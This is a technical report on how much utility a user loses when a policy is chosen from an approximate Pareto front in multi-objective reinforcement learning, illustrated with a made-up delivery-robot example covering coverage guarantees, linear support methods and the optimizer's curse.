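# Utility loss when a policy is chosen from an approximate Pareto front with a misestimated utility

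## Choosing a policy after learning: the set, the utility and three kinds of error

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several rewards, one for each thing the user cares about. A delivery robot might receive one reward for speed and another for safety. The agent learns several ways of behaving, called policies, and the user picks one afterwards, so nobody has to decide in advance how much speed a unit of safety is worth.

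Any of three errors can leave the user with a worse policy than the task allowed. The set may lack the policy that would have suited the user best, the scores listed for its members may be inaccurate, or the system may have misjudged what the user wants.

### Policies and value vectors

The standard model of such a task is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward at every step, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) points out that it differs from the ordinary single-objective model only in that the reward is a vector, with one number per objective.

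A policy π fixes the probability of each action in each state. Its value vector is the discounted reward it collects on average, objective by objective:

v(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Suppose the delivery robot has three policies, each with a value vector (speed, safety). Policy A drives at full speed and has value (10, 0). Policy B is a compromise with value (6, 5). Policy C drives very slowly and has value (0, 10). The example, including its numbers and calculations, was made up for this report.

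With a single reward, all policies can be ranked by value. With several objectives, each policy has a vector of values, and these vectors alone may not determine which policy is better. If policy A is faster than policy B but less safe, choosing between them requires knowing how much speed matters relative to safety. Because there may be no policy that is best on every objective, the agent has to learn a set of them, as Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) explain in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

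### The front, the coverage set and the offered set

We can still rule out some policies without knowing the user's preferences. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A fourth robot policy worth (5, 4) would be worse than B on both objectives, so nobody who likes speed and safety would choose it over B. The Pareto front consists of the value vectors of the policies that no other policy dominates, which for the robot are the vectors of A, B and C.

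A front can be very large, even infinite, and a user may not need all of it. The policies a user needs depend on the utility function u, which maps a value vector to a number expressing how much the user wants it. Here u always applies to expected returns, so it rates a policy's average over many runs, not the outcome of any one run. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every utility in a stated family. If the family consists of all weighted sums of the objectives, the set is a convex coverage set.

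A policy can be on the Pareto front without being needed in a convex coverage set. A policy worth (7, 3), added to the robot's options, would belong on the front, since none of the other three dominates it. With weight a on speed and 1 − a on safety, it scores 3 + 4a, against 5 + a for B and 10a for A. It beats B only when a is above 2/3 and beats A only when a is below 1/2, so it is not the best policy under any weighting. A convex coverage set can therefore leave it out without any loss to users whose utility is a weighted sum.

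Randomising would also remove the policy from the front. If the robot used A on a quarter of its trips and B on the rest, it would average (7, 3.75), which dominates (7, 3). Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, report that where random mixing is allowed, a convex coverage set is enough to build a best policy for any utility that increases in every objective. They also warn that mixing is not always acceptable; patients, for example, would probably object to a random choice of medicine. The robot's operator does not allow mixing either, so the only possible policies are A, B and C.

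In practice, the policy is chosen from the finite set that learning produced, called the offered set, S. This set may contain dominated policies and lack good ones. The coverage gap measures the second defect as the best utility any policy can reach minus the best utility within S, under the same u. In *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) observed that algorithms often cannot produce an exact solution set, and proposed judging approximate ones by how much utility the user loses. One of their two measures, maximal utility loss, is the largest coverage gap over all the utilities a user might have. If the gap is at most ε for every utility in the family, S is an ε-coverage set.

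Some recent systems do not store a list of policies. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) train one neural network that takes the user's preferences as an extra input and changes its behaviour to match. Running such a network at a finite number of preference settings gives an offered set that can be treated like any other.

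### Three forms of utility

The simplest utility is linear. The user puts a weight on each objective, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the utility is the weighted sum. This fits cases where objectives have prices. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the day's normalised market prices. For the robot, with weight a on speed, the utilities are:

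| Policy | Speed | Safety | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10a |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 + a |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10a |

B beats A when 5 + a > 10a, or a < 5/9, and beats C when 5 + a > 10 − 10a, or a > 5/11. So B, the compromise policy, is best only for weights between 5/11 (about 0.455) and 5/9 (about 0.556), which is about a tenth of the weight scale. A is best above that range and C below it. Plotted against a, each policy's utility is a straight line, and the best available utility is the highest line at each weight. It has kinks at 5/11 and 5/9, where two policies tie for best. These weights are called corner weights, as are the ends of the scale, 0 and 1.

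A Chebyshev utility (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point and penalises the largest weighted shortfall from it. For the robot the natural ideal is (10, 10), the best speed and the best safety, though no policy reaches both:

u(v) = −max{ a(10 − speed), (1 − a)(10 − safety) }

At a = 1/2, A and C each score −5 and B scores −2.5. B is best for every a between 1/3 and 5/7, a much wider band than under the linear form, because this utility penalises a policy for doing very badly on one objective. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) uses this plain version. A small defect of this version is that improving an objective other than the worst one adds nothing. At equal weights, (7, 5) scores no better than (6, 5), since safety sets the penalty in both cases. Roijers and colleagues fix this by also subtracting a tiny multiple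 of the summed shortfalls, while Kubo and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation.

In the third form, one objective counts only once another has passed a threshold. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this form for objectives with no common unit, such as money, time and carbon emissions, because people find it hard to state weights for them. In their version, the user ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each except the last. Values above the threshold count as equal to it, and policies that tie are compared on the next objective. If the robot's user ranks safety first with a threshold of 5, A fails, B and C tie because both pass, and B wins on speed.

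A numerical utility that behaves in this way, written for the robot, is:

u(v) = safety, if safety is below 5
u(v) = 5 + speed, if safety is 5 or more

This utility assigns 0 to A, 11 to B and 5 to C. Its ordering differs from Tercan and Prabhu's only when two policies have exactly the same safety below the threshold, where theirs would use speed to break the tie. Unlike the linear and Chebyshev forms, it is discontinuous at the safety threshold, where the utility of a policy with speed 6 jumps from just under 5 to 11.

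### From the list to the chosen policy

Roijers and colleagues divide the process into learning, selection and execution. Their example is a public transport system that must keep both travel time and pollution low, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Planning afresh every morning may take too long, so the operator can instead compute a set of policies once and pick the best one for each day's price.

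Often there is no price to look up. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view, a loss the designer may be unable to put a number on. They argue that a list of policies still helps, because choosing among real alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical ones. But a system that chooses for the user, or narrows down the choice, still needs an estimate of the user's utility. We write û for this estimate, the elicited utility, and u for the true utility.

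Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, describe a system that estimates a user's utility by presenting value vectors from the set and asking which is better. Because people are not always accurate about what they like, the system treats each answer as a comparison of true utilities with random noise added. It fits a Gaussian process to the answers, a statistical model that gives every value vector an estimated utility and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and uses the model to choose the next question. They found that asking people to sort each new item into a running ranking produced better, though still inexact, estimates than separate pairwise questions, and that users preferred it.

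The selection itself is then mechanical. The system takes the offered set S with the value vector v̂(π) listed for each policy, computes û for each, and runs the policy π̂ that comes out highest:

π̂ = argmax{ û(v̂(π)) : π ∈ S }

### The loss and its three sources

The user lives with the true value of the selected policy, judged by the true utility. If Π is the set of all possible policies, the loss is

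L = max{ u(v(π)) : π ∈ Π } − u(v(π̂))

The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no policy is better for the user than the selected one. (Rodriguez-Soto proves that for some utilities no best policy exists, even in a finite decision process. This cannot happen with only three policies.) The formula extends maximal utility loss, which assumes that the user picks correctly from the offered set. Here the choice depends on S, û and v̂, any of which can be wrong. For a user with linear utility whose true weight on speed is 1/2, B is worth 5.5, and A and C are worth 5 each.

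The learned set may be missing a policy. If learning never found B, the system selects A or C, and the loss is 0.5 even if everything else is accurate. A network that accepts any preference as input can also have this error. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that accept the full range of preferences but serve all of them from one corner of the trade-offs. The paper counts a preference as abandoned when the policy delivers less than 90% of a baseline's utility for that preference. With B as the baseline, the robot user's preference would not quite count as abandoned, since 5 is 91% of 5.5.

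A listed value may be wrong. Suppose all three policies are available, but the list overstates A's safety and gives its value as (10, 2). A appears to be worth 6, so the system selects it over B, and the loss is again 0.5. The user also receives 5 after being led to expect 6. Hayes and colleagues caution that learned value vectors are estimates that contain random error and sometimes systematic bias. They recommend evaluating the policies again, separately and thoroughly, before anyone chooses one.

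The estimated utility may be wrong. If the list is complete and correct but the system sets the weight on speed to 0.6 instead of 0.5, A scores 6 and B scores 5.6. The system selects A, and the user again loses 0.5.

The last two cases look the same to an observer, since in both the robot drives flat out and the user is unhappy. Hayes and colleagues distinguish them using a household robot that destroys a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. If the robot overestimated that risk, the value estimate was wrong, but if the risk was real and the owner would gladly have accepted it to save the vase, the utility was wrong. Measuring the policies again would correct the first mistake, but only asking the owner more questions could reveal the second.

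## What an ε-coverage guarantee promises

When learning stops early, or a task has too many policies to find them all, the offered set will lack some good ones. An ε-coverage guarantee limits the resulting utility loss by capping the coverage gap at ε for every utility in a stated family. It covers only the loss from missing policies, not losses that arise because the listed values are wrong or because whoever picks from the set doesn't know the true utility.

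Researchers use three definitions of a good enough set, and the same set can score well on the first and badly on the other two. This happens when the robot's offered set contains A, worth (10, 0), and C, worth (0, 10), but lacks the compromise policy B, worth (6, 5), because learning never found it.

### Three definitions of close enough

The first definition looks only at users with linear utility. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, define an ε-convex coverage set as one whose coverage gap is at most ε for every weight vector w:

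max{ w·v(π) : π ∈ Π } − max{ w·v(π) : π ∈ S } ≤ ε, for all w

Here w·v is the weighted sum of the objectives. The set {A, C} satisfies this with ε = 0.5, so a user with linear utility loses at most half a unit when B is missing.

A set of policies is an additive ε-Pareto set if, for every possible policy, it contains one that falls short of that policy by at most ε on each objective. This condition does not depend on weights. Compared with B, policy A has more speed but 5 units less safety, and C has more safety but 6 units less speed. The smallest ε for {A, C} is therefore 5, ten times the figure for linear users.

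*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter version, the τ-Pareto front. It defines the distance between two value vectors as their largest difference in any coordinate, including coordinates where the offered policy is better. A policy worth (10, 4.5) would fall only 0.5 short of B but lie at distance 4 from it. Any τ-Pareto front is also an additive τ-Pareto set, because the shortfall can never exceed the distance.

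The third definition uses ratios. In *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000) studied how to choose which websites to query when cost, delay and quality all matter. For every possible solution, their ε-approximate Pareto curve contains one whose scores, multiplied by 1 + ε, are at least as good on every objective. If all scores are positive and the utility is linear, the set gives every user at least 1/(1 + ε) of the best achievable utility, because the bound on each objective also applies to their weighted sum.

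No ε is large enough to make {A, C} pass this test, because A has zero safety and no multiple of zero reaches B's 5. C has the same problem with speed. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis avoid such cases by allowing only positive scores, but the smallest ε then depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every score turns A into (11, 1) and B into (7, 6), and the smallest ε becomes 5. Adding 10 instead reduces it to 0.5. The additive definition does not depend on where the scale starts, though it does depend on the units. It is easier to apply in reinforcement learning, where energy use and other penalties usually enter as negative rewards.

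The ratio version has the advantage that a small set always exists. The proof lays a grid over the space of scores, with each line 1 + ε times further out than the last, and keeps one policy from the front in every cell that contains any. If two objectives each range from 1 to 1,000 and ε is 0.1, each axis has 73 strips and the grid has 5,329 cells. So 5,329 policies are enough even for a task with 20 states and 4 actions, which has about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies. A third objective raises the number of cells to 389,017, so the method suits tasks with few objectives.

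Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that an algorithm can efficiently build a small approximate Pareto set exactly when it can efficiently solve a narrower problem. Given a target for each objective, it must either find a solution that meets all the targets or establish that no solution exceeds every one of them by a factor of 1 + ε. Bökler, Chimani and Jasper (2026), in *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets for APX-Hard Multiobjective Problems*, keep the ratio definition but give each objective its own factor and require an exact match on one objective.

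The difference between 0.5 and 5 for the same set comes from the ban on random mixing. If the robot could use A on 55% of its trips and C on 45%, it would average (5.5, 4.5), which is 0.5 short of B on both objectives and matches the linear figure. By the minimax theorem, the smallest ε for linear weights always equals the smallest additive ε that mixtures of the offered policies can achieve. A linear guarantee is therefore much more useful to an operator who accepts mixing than to one who does not, such as the robot's operator.

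### From a distance to a loss of utility

A shortfall of 5 on one objective matters to a user only through the utility function. Suppose that u never falls when an objective rises, and that for any two value vectors x and y

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L · max{ |xᵢ − yᵢ| : i = 1, …, d }

where d is the number of objectives. L is then the Lipschitz constant of u in the largest-coordinate norm. It limits how much the utility can change when no objective changes by more than one unit. Under these conditions, an additive ε-Pareto set has a coverage gap of at most Lε.

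The following proof was worked out for this report. Let v* be the value vector of the user's best policy, and let v be the value vector of an offered policy that falls at most ε short of v* on each objective. Let m be the vector that has the smaller of their two values on each objective. Since m is never more than ε below v*, the Lipschitz condition gives u(m) ≥ u(v*) − Lε. Since v is at least as good as m on every objective, u(v) ≥ u(m). So the offered policy is worth at least u(v*) − Lε to the user.

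For a linear utility whose weights sum to 1, L is 1, because a weighted average cannot change by more than the largest change in any component. Every additive ε-Pareto set is therefore also an ε-convex coverage set. The bound is very loose for {A, C}, where it is 5 but the true gap is at most 0.5.

The bound is exact for a user with an equal-weight Chebyshev utility. That utility is minus half the larger of the two shortfalls from (10, 10), so L is 1/2 and the bound is 2.5. B scores −2.5 and A and C both score −5, so the gap equals the bound. No smaller multiple of ε would bound the loss for all increasing utilities. The bound does not apply to the threshold utility, which has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps when safety reaches 5.

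### Why the gap peaks at a corner weight

Verifying a linear guarantee directly would require checking infinitely many weights. However, the coverage gap reaches its maximum at one of the corner weights of the offered set, so checking that finite set of weights is enough. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015), in *Computing CCSs for Faster Multi-objective Coordination*, credit this theorem to Hsien-Te Cheng, who proved it in 1988 while working on decision problems with hidden states.

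With two objectives, a single offered policy is the best in the set between any two neighbouring corner weights, so the best offered utility is a straight line over that interval. The best achievable utility is the highest of many straight lines, one for each possible policy, so it is convex, meaning that it can only bend upwards. Subtracting a straight line from a convex curve leaves a convex curve, which is highest over an interval at one of its ends. The gap between the best achievable and best offered utility over each interval is therefore largest at a corner weight.

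The corner weights of {A, C} are 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Weight on speed | Best of A, B and C | Best of A and C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 5.46 | 5.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.48 | 5.48 | 5.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 5.52 | 5.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.54 | 5.54 | 5.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

The gap is zero until the weight reaches 5/11, where B overtakes C. It rises to 0.5 where A and C tie, then returns to zero at 5/9 and stays there. A test at evenly spaced weights can miss the gap completely. For example, the gap is zero at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a test at those six weights would suggest that {A, C} loses no utility.

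With more than two objectives, the weight range divides into flat-sided regions instead of intervals, and the gap is largest at a corner of one of these regions. Small problems have a manageable number of corners. For two objectives, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek count fewer corners than policies, excluding the ends of the weight range. For three, they count about twice as many corners as policies.

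### Optimistic linear support

The theorem shows where to look for the largest gap, but the gap's size depends on the best achievable utility at that weight, which is unknown until the task is solved for that weight. Optimistic linear support, which Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek present, therefore calculates the highest utility an undiscovered policy could have. It relies on an inner solver, a single-objective algorithm that takes a weight vector and returns the best policy for it.

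On the robot task, the method first calls the solver with all the weight on speed, then with all of it on safety. The solver returns A and C. These answers also prove that no policy has speed or safety above 10, so the best policy consistent with them would have value (10, 10).

The set {A, C} has one new corner weight, 0.5, where A and C are each worth 5. The imagined policy would be worth 10 there, so the largest possible improvement is 5. If the method stopped now, it could certify that the gap is at most 5. The true gap is 0.5, but finding that out requires solving the task at weight 0.5, which reveals B.

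Adding B to the set creates new corner weights at 5/11 and 5/9. The solver's third answer also shows that no policy can be worth more than 5.5 at equal weights, so speed and safety can add up to at most 11. Within that limit, the best imaginable policy at 5/11 is (1, 10), worth 5.91 against the 5.45 available from the set. At 5/9 it is (10, 1), worth 6 against 5.56. The certificate is the larger of these two gaps, about 0.45, down from 5. The method finds these imagined policies by solving a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear limits.

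Two more solver calls, at 5/11 and 5/9, find no improvement on the policies already found. The possible improvement is now zero at every corner, so the set is complete. Finding the three policies and proving that no others were needed took five calls. An example in *Computing CCSs for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* also finds three policies in five calls, without generating the seven other candidates.

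A user who can tolerate some error may stop earlier. The method ranks corner weights by their possible improvement, measured as a share of the optimistic value, and ignores any whose share is at most a chosen ε. With ε set to 10%, it would have stopped after the third call, when the two remaining shares were below 8%. Roijers (2015) notes in *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning* that if the method runs out of time first, the largest possible improvement still in the queue serves as the bound.

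All of this assumes an exact solver. If the solver had wrongly returned A at equal weights, the method would have taken 5 as the maximum value of any policy at those weights and reported {A, C} as complete with a gap of zero.

### When the solver is only approximate

In *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty* (2014), Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues adapted the method to solvers that guarantee at least 1 − ε of the best utility at each weight. A policy from such a solver may not be the best at any weight, so the algorithm recomputes all corner weights whenever it finds a new policy. It also raises the optimistic bounds to allow for what the solver may have missed. They proved that the method stops after finitely many solver calls and that its set gives every user with a linear utility function at least 1 − ε of the best achievable utility. Here ε is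 a fraction of the best utility, which must be positive for the guarantee to make sense, whereas Alegre and colleagues define ε as a fixed amount.

The published algorithm does not quite match this definition, because its linear program adds ε to each utility the solver achieved, as if ε were an absolute error. If a solver with ε = 0.1 returns a policy worth 10, the optimum could be as high as 11.1, not 10.1. The bound is guaranteed as written only if no utility exceeds 1. Dividing the solver's result by 1 − ε would fix this.

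The guarantee requires a good solver whose error bound, ε, is known. Without a known ε, the algorithm cannot compute the remaining error or prioritize corners, so it picks the next one at random. The method also assumes that the value vector of each policy it finds can be computed exactly.

Roijers and colleagues had no such ε in their experiments. They planned road maintenance with uncertain delays, trading cost against traffic disruption, and used a planner that samples possible futures and offers no guarantee on the result. To measure its error, they solved 12 small instances exactly, which took about 40 minutes each on average. With 20 seconds per planner call, the approximate method took under 3 minutes and found an optimal set in 42% of cases. As they point out, this check is not feasible for larger problems, so nobody knows whether the method is as accurate on them.

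### GPI linear support

GPI linear support, a method from Alegre and colleagues, also works through corner weights but chooses among them differently. GPI stands for generalized policy improvement, a way of combining policies the agent has already stored. In each state, the agent takes the action that looks best under any of these policies, given the current weights. The combined policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as each stored one at those weights.

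At each step, the algorithm calculates how much this combination improves on the best stored policy at each corner weight, then trains a new policy at the corner where the improvement is largest. When training meets the solver's stopping criterion, the algorithm marks that corner as finished. It adds the new policy, drops any that are no longer best at any weight, and recalculates the corners. It repeats these steps until every corner is finished.

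The ranking works in the opposite direction from optimistic linear support. The earlier method asks how much improvement might be possible, and so it always has an upper bound on the gap to report. GPI linear support asks how much improvement is certain, which helps decide where to train but leaves open how much is still missing. Its ε comes from the solver. If each finished corner has a policy within ε of the best one there, the gap is at most ε at every corner of the final set and, by Cheng's theorem, at every other weight too. (Alegre and colleagues have a separate bound for unfinished runs, based on how far a new weight lies from those already trained.)

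A robot solver accurate only to within 0.5 could return A at equal weights and finish. The algorithm would then stop with {A, C}, and the promised ε of 0.5 would be exactly right. But if the operator believed the solver was exact, the same run would seem to prove that nothing was missing. Neural-network training usually stops because the training budget runs out or the score levels off, and neither proves that the policy is within a known distance of the best.

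Alegre and colleagues limited training to 4,000 learning steps per round on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard task in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. An earlier method that chose its weights by optimistic linear support kept adding suboptimal policies, chose poor weights to train on next, and converged on an incomplete set. GPI linear support quickly brought the largest gap close to zero. It handled an imperfect solver much better in this experiment, but the researchers could tell only because the task is small enough for them to know the best achievable utilities.

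### Certifying a front of any shape

Methods based on linear weights cannot find policies that are on the Pareto front but are not best for any weighting. A policy worth (7, 3) would be an example if the robot had one. Röpke and colleagues designed an algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), that can find these policies too. Its inner solver, the Pareto oracle, takes a target vector and must either return an undominated policy that beats the target on every objective or correctly report that none exists.

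For the robot, IPRO starts by maximising speed and safety separately. This gives A and C and shows that every policy on the front lies in the box between (0, 0) and (10, 10). The corner (10, 10) is 10 units from both A and C in the largest-coordinate norm, so the first certificate is 10.

IPRO then queries the oracle for a policy better than (0, 0) on both objectives and receives B. The oracle only returns a policy that no other policy beats on both objectives, so any remaining policy must lie below (6, 10) or below (10, 5). The first point is 5 units from B and the second is 4, so the certificate falls to 5. IPRO next queries for a policy with speed above 6 and safety above 0, and for one with safety above 5 and speed above 0. The oracle finds neither, so no space remains where another policy could lie, and the certificate reaches zero.

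In general, IPRO keeps a list of upper corners that enclose everything still undiscovered. The distance from any policy on the front to the nearest offered policy is at most the largest distance from any of these corners to its nearest offered policy. Multiplying that largest distance by L gives a bound on the coverage gap for any increasing utility with Lipschitz constant L.

Covering more utilities takes more work. Röpke and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of rounds. For a robot with scores from 0 to 10 and a tolerance of 1, the bound is 19 rounds with two objectives, 271 with three and 3,439 with four.

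The oracle is also harder to build than a single-objective solver. Finding a deterministic policy with memory of past events that beats a given target is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues replaced the oracle with standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which can miss such a policy even when one exists. If a later result contradicts an earlier answer, IPRO returns to that answer and replays the steps from there. If no later result contradicts an error, the error remains and the certificate is wrong.

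The experiments still show that linear methods can miss policies on the front. On Deep Sea Treasure, whose front has inward-curving stretches, IPRO found every known policy on the front with two of its three learning algorithms. GPI linear support left some policy on the front an average of 5.2 units from the nearest one it found, though a user with linear utility would lose nothing from the missing policies. On a mining task designed to have no such stretches, GPI linear support did slightly better, at 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. Röpke and colleagues measured these distances against the combined results of all the methods tested, which they used as an estimate of the true front.

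### Worst case and average

Maximum utility loss is the gap for the worst-served user in the family. Expected utility, the other measure Zintgraf and colleagues proposed, takes the best utility available in the set at each user's preference weights and averages these values according to how likely each preference is.

For the robot, the average loss can be much smaller than the maximum loss. If all weights are equally likely, {A, C} has an expected utility of 7.5, and adding B raises it only to about 7.525. The average loss is 0.025, one-twentieth of the maximum. If everyone's weight on speed instead lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the average loss is about 0.25, ten times larger, for the same set and the same maximum.

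Expected utility is easier to measure than maximum utility loss because it needs only the policies in the set. Maximum utility loss also requires the best achievable utility, which is unknown in most large tasks. But high expected utility does not guarantee a good result for any particular user, since a few badly served preferences hardly affect the average.

Sometimes most preferences are served badly. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, describes one way this can happen in a network that takes preferences as input. During training, the agent receives a preference and tries to act on it, but often achieves a different trade-off. Hindsight relabeling stores the attempt as if the agent had been asked for that trade-off, so that the data can be reused. If a simulated hopping robot falls over after a few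 steps, the network learns from those steps as though they were the requested behavior.

The researchers compared training with and without relabeling in 36 combinations of four algorithms and nine simulated control tasks, mostly walking and running. The algorithms paired two learning rules with two ways of choosing training preferences. Relabeling lowered expected utility in 19 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, raised it in one, and made no clear difference in the other 16.

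In the harmed combinations, an average of 69% of preferences counted as abandoned under the study's 90% test, which compared each network with the same algorithm trained without relabeling. Counting the distinct trade-offs a network offered would not have reliably revealed this. In one of the worst cases, the network still offered varied trade-offs but performed worse everywhere, and every preference counted as abandoned.

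The damage depended on how much of the data was relabeled. In the hopping task the researchers examined most closely, performance was maintained when they relabeled half of the stored steps, fell slightly at three-quarters and collapsed when they relabeled everything. Blending each original request with a quarter of the achieved trade-off reduced the abandoned share from 69% to 6% and returned 16 of the 19 harmed combinations to normal. The tests covered only simulated tasks with two or three objectives, and the comparison networks were imperfect, so the true losses may be larger.

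Of the four algorithms, a neural-network version of GPI linear support had the largest loss, on a running task. It still selected weights as Alegre and colleagues prescribe. But their guarantee depends on training that produces a nearly optimal policy at each selected weight, and training with relabeling no longer did this.

### The true utility must be in the family

Even with a perfect solver, the guarantee holds only for utilities in the stated family. This family is weighted sums for optimistic linear support and GPI linear support, and increasing utilities with a known Lipschitz constant for IPRO. The algorithms have no access to the user's true utility, so they can't check whether it is in the family. The certificate of 0.5 for {A, C} is correct for every user with a linear utility, but the Chebyshev user with equal weights loses 2.5, and the user who insists on a safety of at least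 5 loses 6.

A family can also have the right form but be too narrow. Suppose the operator is sure that the weight on speed is at least 0.6. Policy A alone is then a perfect coverage set, with a certificate of zero. But if the user's weight on speed is really 0.2, A is worth 2 and C is worth 8, so the loss is 6.

In a milder case from the road maintenance experiments, Roijers and colleagues also tried a method that concentrates on weights the user is thought likely to have. When they restricted the likely weights to those giving cost at least half the total, the method's largest error within that range averaged 43, compared with 52 when it searched all weights evenly. Over the full range of weights, the largest error rose from 52 to 71.

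## When the values listed for the policies are wrong

The robot's operator can choose badly even with all three policies on offer and the user's weights known exactly, because the system compares the policies' listed values, which may differ from the true ones. The difference for each policy is its value-estimate error. Hayes and colleagues note that a planning algorithm with a model of the task can often compute value vectors exactly, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm has to estimate them from experience.

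### An undervalued policy and an overvalued one

Hayes and colleagues describe two ways a user can lose utility when the listed values are wrong. If the best policy's listed value is too low, the system may not select it. If the selected policy's listed value is wrong, the user gets a different utility from the one expected.

Suppose the user's weight on speed is 0.52 and the list gives B's value as (5, 4.5) instead of (6, 5):

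| Policy | True utility | Listed utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| B | 5.52 | 4.76 |
| C | 4.80 | 4.80 |

The system selects A, and the user loses 0.32. Nothing afterwards reveals the mistake, because A delivers exactly the 5.2 listed for it. The loss is the same as if learning had never found B. With a listed value of (5, 4.5), B does not look best at any weight, so the system serves every user with a linear utility as if the set were {A, C}. An algorithm that drops such policies, such as GPI linear support, would delete B.

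The list may also overvalue a worse policy, as in the earlier example where it overstated A's safety. If it instead overstates A's speed and lists A as (12, 0), A again appears to be worth 6 at equal weights, so the user chooses it, receives 5 and loses 0.5.

Overvaluing A can do more harm than leaving B out of the list. The overvalued A looks best at every weight above 5/11, so every user who should get B gets A instead. For a user just above 5/11, B is worth about 5.45 and A only about 4.55, a loss of nearly 0.91. If B were missing and the other values were correct, that user would get C and lose almost nothing, and no linear user would lose more than 0.5.

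Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the user's disappointment from the loss. They study how firms pick the best-performing option from a randomised experiment, and their definitions fit a list of policies equally well:

listed utility of selected − true utility of selected = (listed utility of selected − true utility of best) + loss

The left-hand side is the overstatement, the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of its forecast utility. When A is overvalued, the overstatement is 1, the sum of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. When B is undervalued, it is 0, the sum of −0.32 and a loss of 0.32, so the user can lose utility even when the chosen policy performs exactly as forecast.

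An error that does not change the ranking causes no loss of utility. At a weight of 0.52, B's utility is 0.32 higher than A's, so B's listed utility could be 0.3 too low without changing the choice. If every listed utility is within δ of the true one, choosing from the list loses at most 2δ of utility. This term also appears in the bound on the combined loss.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

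Even when the estimates are unbiased, so that each policy's listed utility is correct on average, the listed utility of the selected policy tends to be too high. A policy can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be high, so picking the top one favours policies whose utility was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

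Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the selected policy's listed utility is, on average, at least as high as its true utility. The selected policy's listed utility is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, or the system would not have selected it. Its true utility is no higher than the best policy's. Its overstatement is therefore at least as large as the best policy's overstatement, which is zero on average.

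Combining this argument with Berman and colleagues' equation gives an upper limit on the average loss, derived for this report. On average, the selected policy's listed utility is at least the true utility of the best policy, so the first term on the equation's right-hand side is not negative on average. The average loss therefore cannot exceed the average disappointment. An operator who makes many such choices can record how far results fall short of the listed values and use the average shortfall as an upper limit on the average loss from choosing wrongly within the set. This limit holds only if the estimates are unbiased, and it does not apply to any single choice.

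Suppose each utility listed for the robot at equal weights has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The system then selects B only about 48% of the time. On average, the user expects a utility of 6.05 but receives 5.24, a disappointment of 0.81. B would have given 5.5, so the average loss is 0.26.

The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, because each one is another chance for an estimate that is far too high. In Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the average overstatement for options with equal true values and independent normal errors is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Each extra option adds less than the one before. So adding policies to close a coverage gap will usually make the forecast for the selected policy more optimistic.

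Equal options produce the greatest disappointment but no loss, since it doesn't matter which one the system picks. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. Their published disappointment figures were too low because of a simulation error, so the table uses the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007). The last column, calculated for this report, multiplies the chance of a wrong choice by the smallest loss such a choice can cause.

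| Spacing, in standard deviations of the error | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best | Average loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
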